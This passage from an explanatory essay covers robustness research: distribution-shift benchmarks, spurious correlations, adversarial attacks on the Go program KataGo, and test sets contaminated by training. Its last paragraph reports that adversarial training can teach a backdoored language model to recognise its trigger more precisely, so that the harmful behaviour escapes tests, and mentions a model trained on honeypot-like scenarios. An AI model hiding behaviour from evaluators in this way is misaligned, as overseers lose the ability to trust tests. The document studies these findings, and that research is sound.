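Suppose models that score 80 percent on the original test usually score 70 on the new one, and models that score 85 usually score 76. A model with scores of 80 and 73 has an effective robustness of 3 points. A model with scores of 85 and 76 has none, although it does better on the new photographs. The team also measured relative robustness, which is how much a special training method changes a model's accuracy on the new photographs. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

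In this field, adversarial training usually means training on images with small pixel changes designed to mislead the classifier. It protected models against such changes, but this protection was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05). Resistance to synthetic blur, noise and similar corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The robot-training methods also had strengths that could not be predicted from their stated targets.

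Adversarial training helped more when the new test resembled the training. One test scored each classifier on its worst result among neighboring video frames, which look nearly identical to people. On two video collections, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But their general accuracy had fallen so much that, for one common type of network, they scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on those frames than the ordinary versions. The method did better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and scored 5.7 points higher than its ordinary version.

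Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several of the natural shifts. The gains were mostly small, and not every large dataset helped. One model trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, but another trained on the same images did slightly worse than the trend predicted. When Taori and colleagues varied the number of images or categories within ImageNet, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation.

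Later research on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, supports this. CLIP did remarkably well on several shifted test sets. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) cites evidence that this came from the nature of its training data, not just the quantity, but adds that nobody knows which features of the data mattered. One possible explanation was that the training data already contained images much like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that removing such images greatly affected performance but that similarity could not fully explain CLIP's success.

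### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same trend in other kinds of images, using more than 3,000 trained models. Among 1,060 models tested on a remake of a well-known set of small photographs, the score on the original set explained 99.7 percent of the variation in the score on the remake, after both were converted to a scale based on the bell curve. For satellite images from later years, the original score explained 98.4 percent of the variation, even though the new score was each model's accuracy in the region where it did worst.

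Other shifts did not follow this trend. In one dataset, models had to detect tumors in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the original hospitals had anywhere from about 50 percent (no better than guessing) to 95 percent accuracy at the new one, so a developer could not have used the original test to predict which models would do well there.

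Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy on both the original and the new images. It changed the relation between the two accuracies for wildlife photographs from new cameras, but not for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles prepared models for new wildlife cameras but were of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. If so, varied data would help most when it varies in the same way as the new situations, as it did for the network that found objects on a table.

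The paper also gives a simple mathematical model of the trend. Two classes of data form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds and changes their spread. If the classifier is linear and part of the movement is in a random direction unrelated to it, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ c · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the matching position on the bell curve, and c depends on the shift but not on the classifier. With c = 0.7, original accuracies of 95 and 99 percent become about 88 and 95 percent. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows.

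This result fails if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift, because two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can then perform very differently. Good average performance may therefore be useful evidence about new situations unrelated to the system's weaknesses, but poor evidence about situations that someone has selected to exploit them. However, the theoretical model is far simpler than real images, and the tumor data did not follow the trend even without an adversary.

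### Groups hidden in the average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) qualified the trend further in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched shifted test sets for large groups of examples on which models with better ordinary accuracy did worse. They selected the examples using the results of some models and checked the pattern on others. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 within a selected group of 55,000 of the 71,433 images.

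The overall correlation was positive because the better models did much better on the remaining 23 percent of the images. Models that improved overall did worse on some patients, including those with an enlarged central part of the chest. A hospital with many such patients could get worse results by choosing the model that was more accurate overall.

These groups made up about half of a set of online comments that models had to check for toxicity, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, and only 6 percent of a set of sketches. Randomly chosen groups still showed the positive trend. An algorithm searched for groups that would reverse the trend, so the results show that such groups exist but not how often a deployed system would face one.

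One possible cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps in training but misleads elsewhere, like the position of the coin at the end of the level. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the relation negative. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular test sets show the positive trend because they lack shifts that make spurious patterns harmful. If so, success on these sets is weak evidence of success where those patterns change.

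Larger models have not removed the problem. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that models pretrained on very large datasets did well on controlled tests but often less well on real-world data. Spurious correlations were harder for models than the other shifts, even several of those combined. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes models that combine images and text as prone to spurious correlations and often weak in specialized fields.

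The newer work therefore supports focusing on what the training data contain. It also shows that a positive trend on a whole test set does not mean that spurious patterns do little harm.

### Superhuman Go programs and new attacks

Defenses against deliberate attacks are also hard to test because people keep finding new attacks. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of proven robustness, describes a recurring cycle in which researchers design a defense against one attack and others defeat it with a different one. Go programs seem like a good place to break this cycle, since the rules limit the possible moves and the best programs play far better than any person.

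Researchers trained an adversary that won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the leading open-source Go program. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captured the ring. It was otherwise weak enough that amateurs could beat it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

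- **Known positions.** KataGo's developer had added positions from ring attacks to its training. Starting in late 2022, it played a small share of its practice games against itself from those positions.
- **Repeated attack and defense.** The team trained a new adversary, trained KataGo to beat it, and continued in this way for nine rounds. In the defense stages, 18 percent of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary.
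- **A different network.** The team trained a new Go program based on a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which analyzes the board through small local patterns.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program, and the table shows how often the adversaries won. A program plays better when it searches more possible continuations before moving. Each search step is called a visit, and KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

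| Defense | New attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
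| Different network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the stone-gift attack, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones. It then could not capture in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This was a new kind of failure, but most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to counter. KataGo had trained on many examples of the ring but had learned to resist only certain forms of it.

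After nine rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to them. A separately trained adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, after using less than 5 percent as much computing as KataGo's training. A developer who had tested KataGo only against the adversaries from its training would have expected it to lose far less often to the new one.

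The defenses did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, that adversary won only 4 percent of games, and further training did not help it much. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. In their own experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defense. They also suspect that playing against copies of itself gives a program too little variety.

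These win rates do not measure how often KataGo would fail against ordinary opponents, who do not usually build rings. They matter when opponents can study the program and choose their moves accordingly. Such opponents do not need much computing power, since a human expert reproduced several of the attacks.

### Tests that have become training data

In February 2024, KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from two of the new attacks to its training. KataGo's later results on those positions mostly showed whether it had learned them. To find out whether the weakness remained, Tseng and colleagues had to train another adversary, which produced the larger ring in the table.

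Uesato and colleagues found the same problem when they retested agents on situations where the agents had failed during training. For most of the humanoid agents, this found a failure sooner than random testing did. But one humanoid handled all of its old failure cases and still fell from other starting positions. The racing cars, whose training was partly adversarial, also handled every old failure case that could occur in the test. Random testing then found new crashes, which shows that an agent can learn the particular cases in a test and still have the underlying weakness.

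Tests built from one model's failures can also become outdated even if no model trains on them. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A photographs were especially hard for ResNet-50 and similar models, so rapid progress on them was a poor measure of progress on new photographs in general.

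Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping some of the failures they find out of training. Suppose a search finds 200 failures, the developers train on 100 of them, and the system then handles 95 of those but only 60 of the other 100. The second figure better estimates how well the repair works on failures that this search can find. It still does not cover failures that only a different search would find, which is why Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary that had no part in the nine rounds.

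Near-copies of a test in the training data have a similar effect, as with the Claude model trained on scenarios like the honeypots. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that adversarial training can even teach a model with a hidden harmful behavior to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that the behavior no longer appears in tests.
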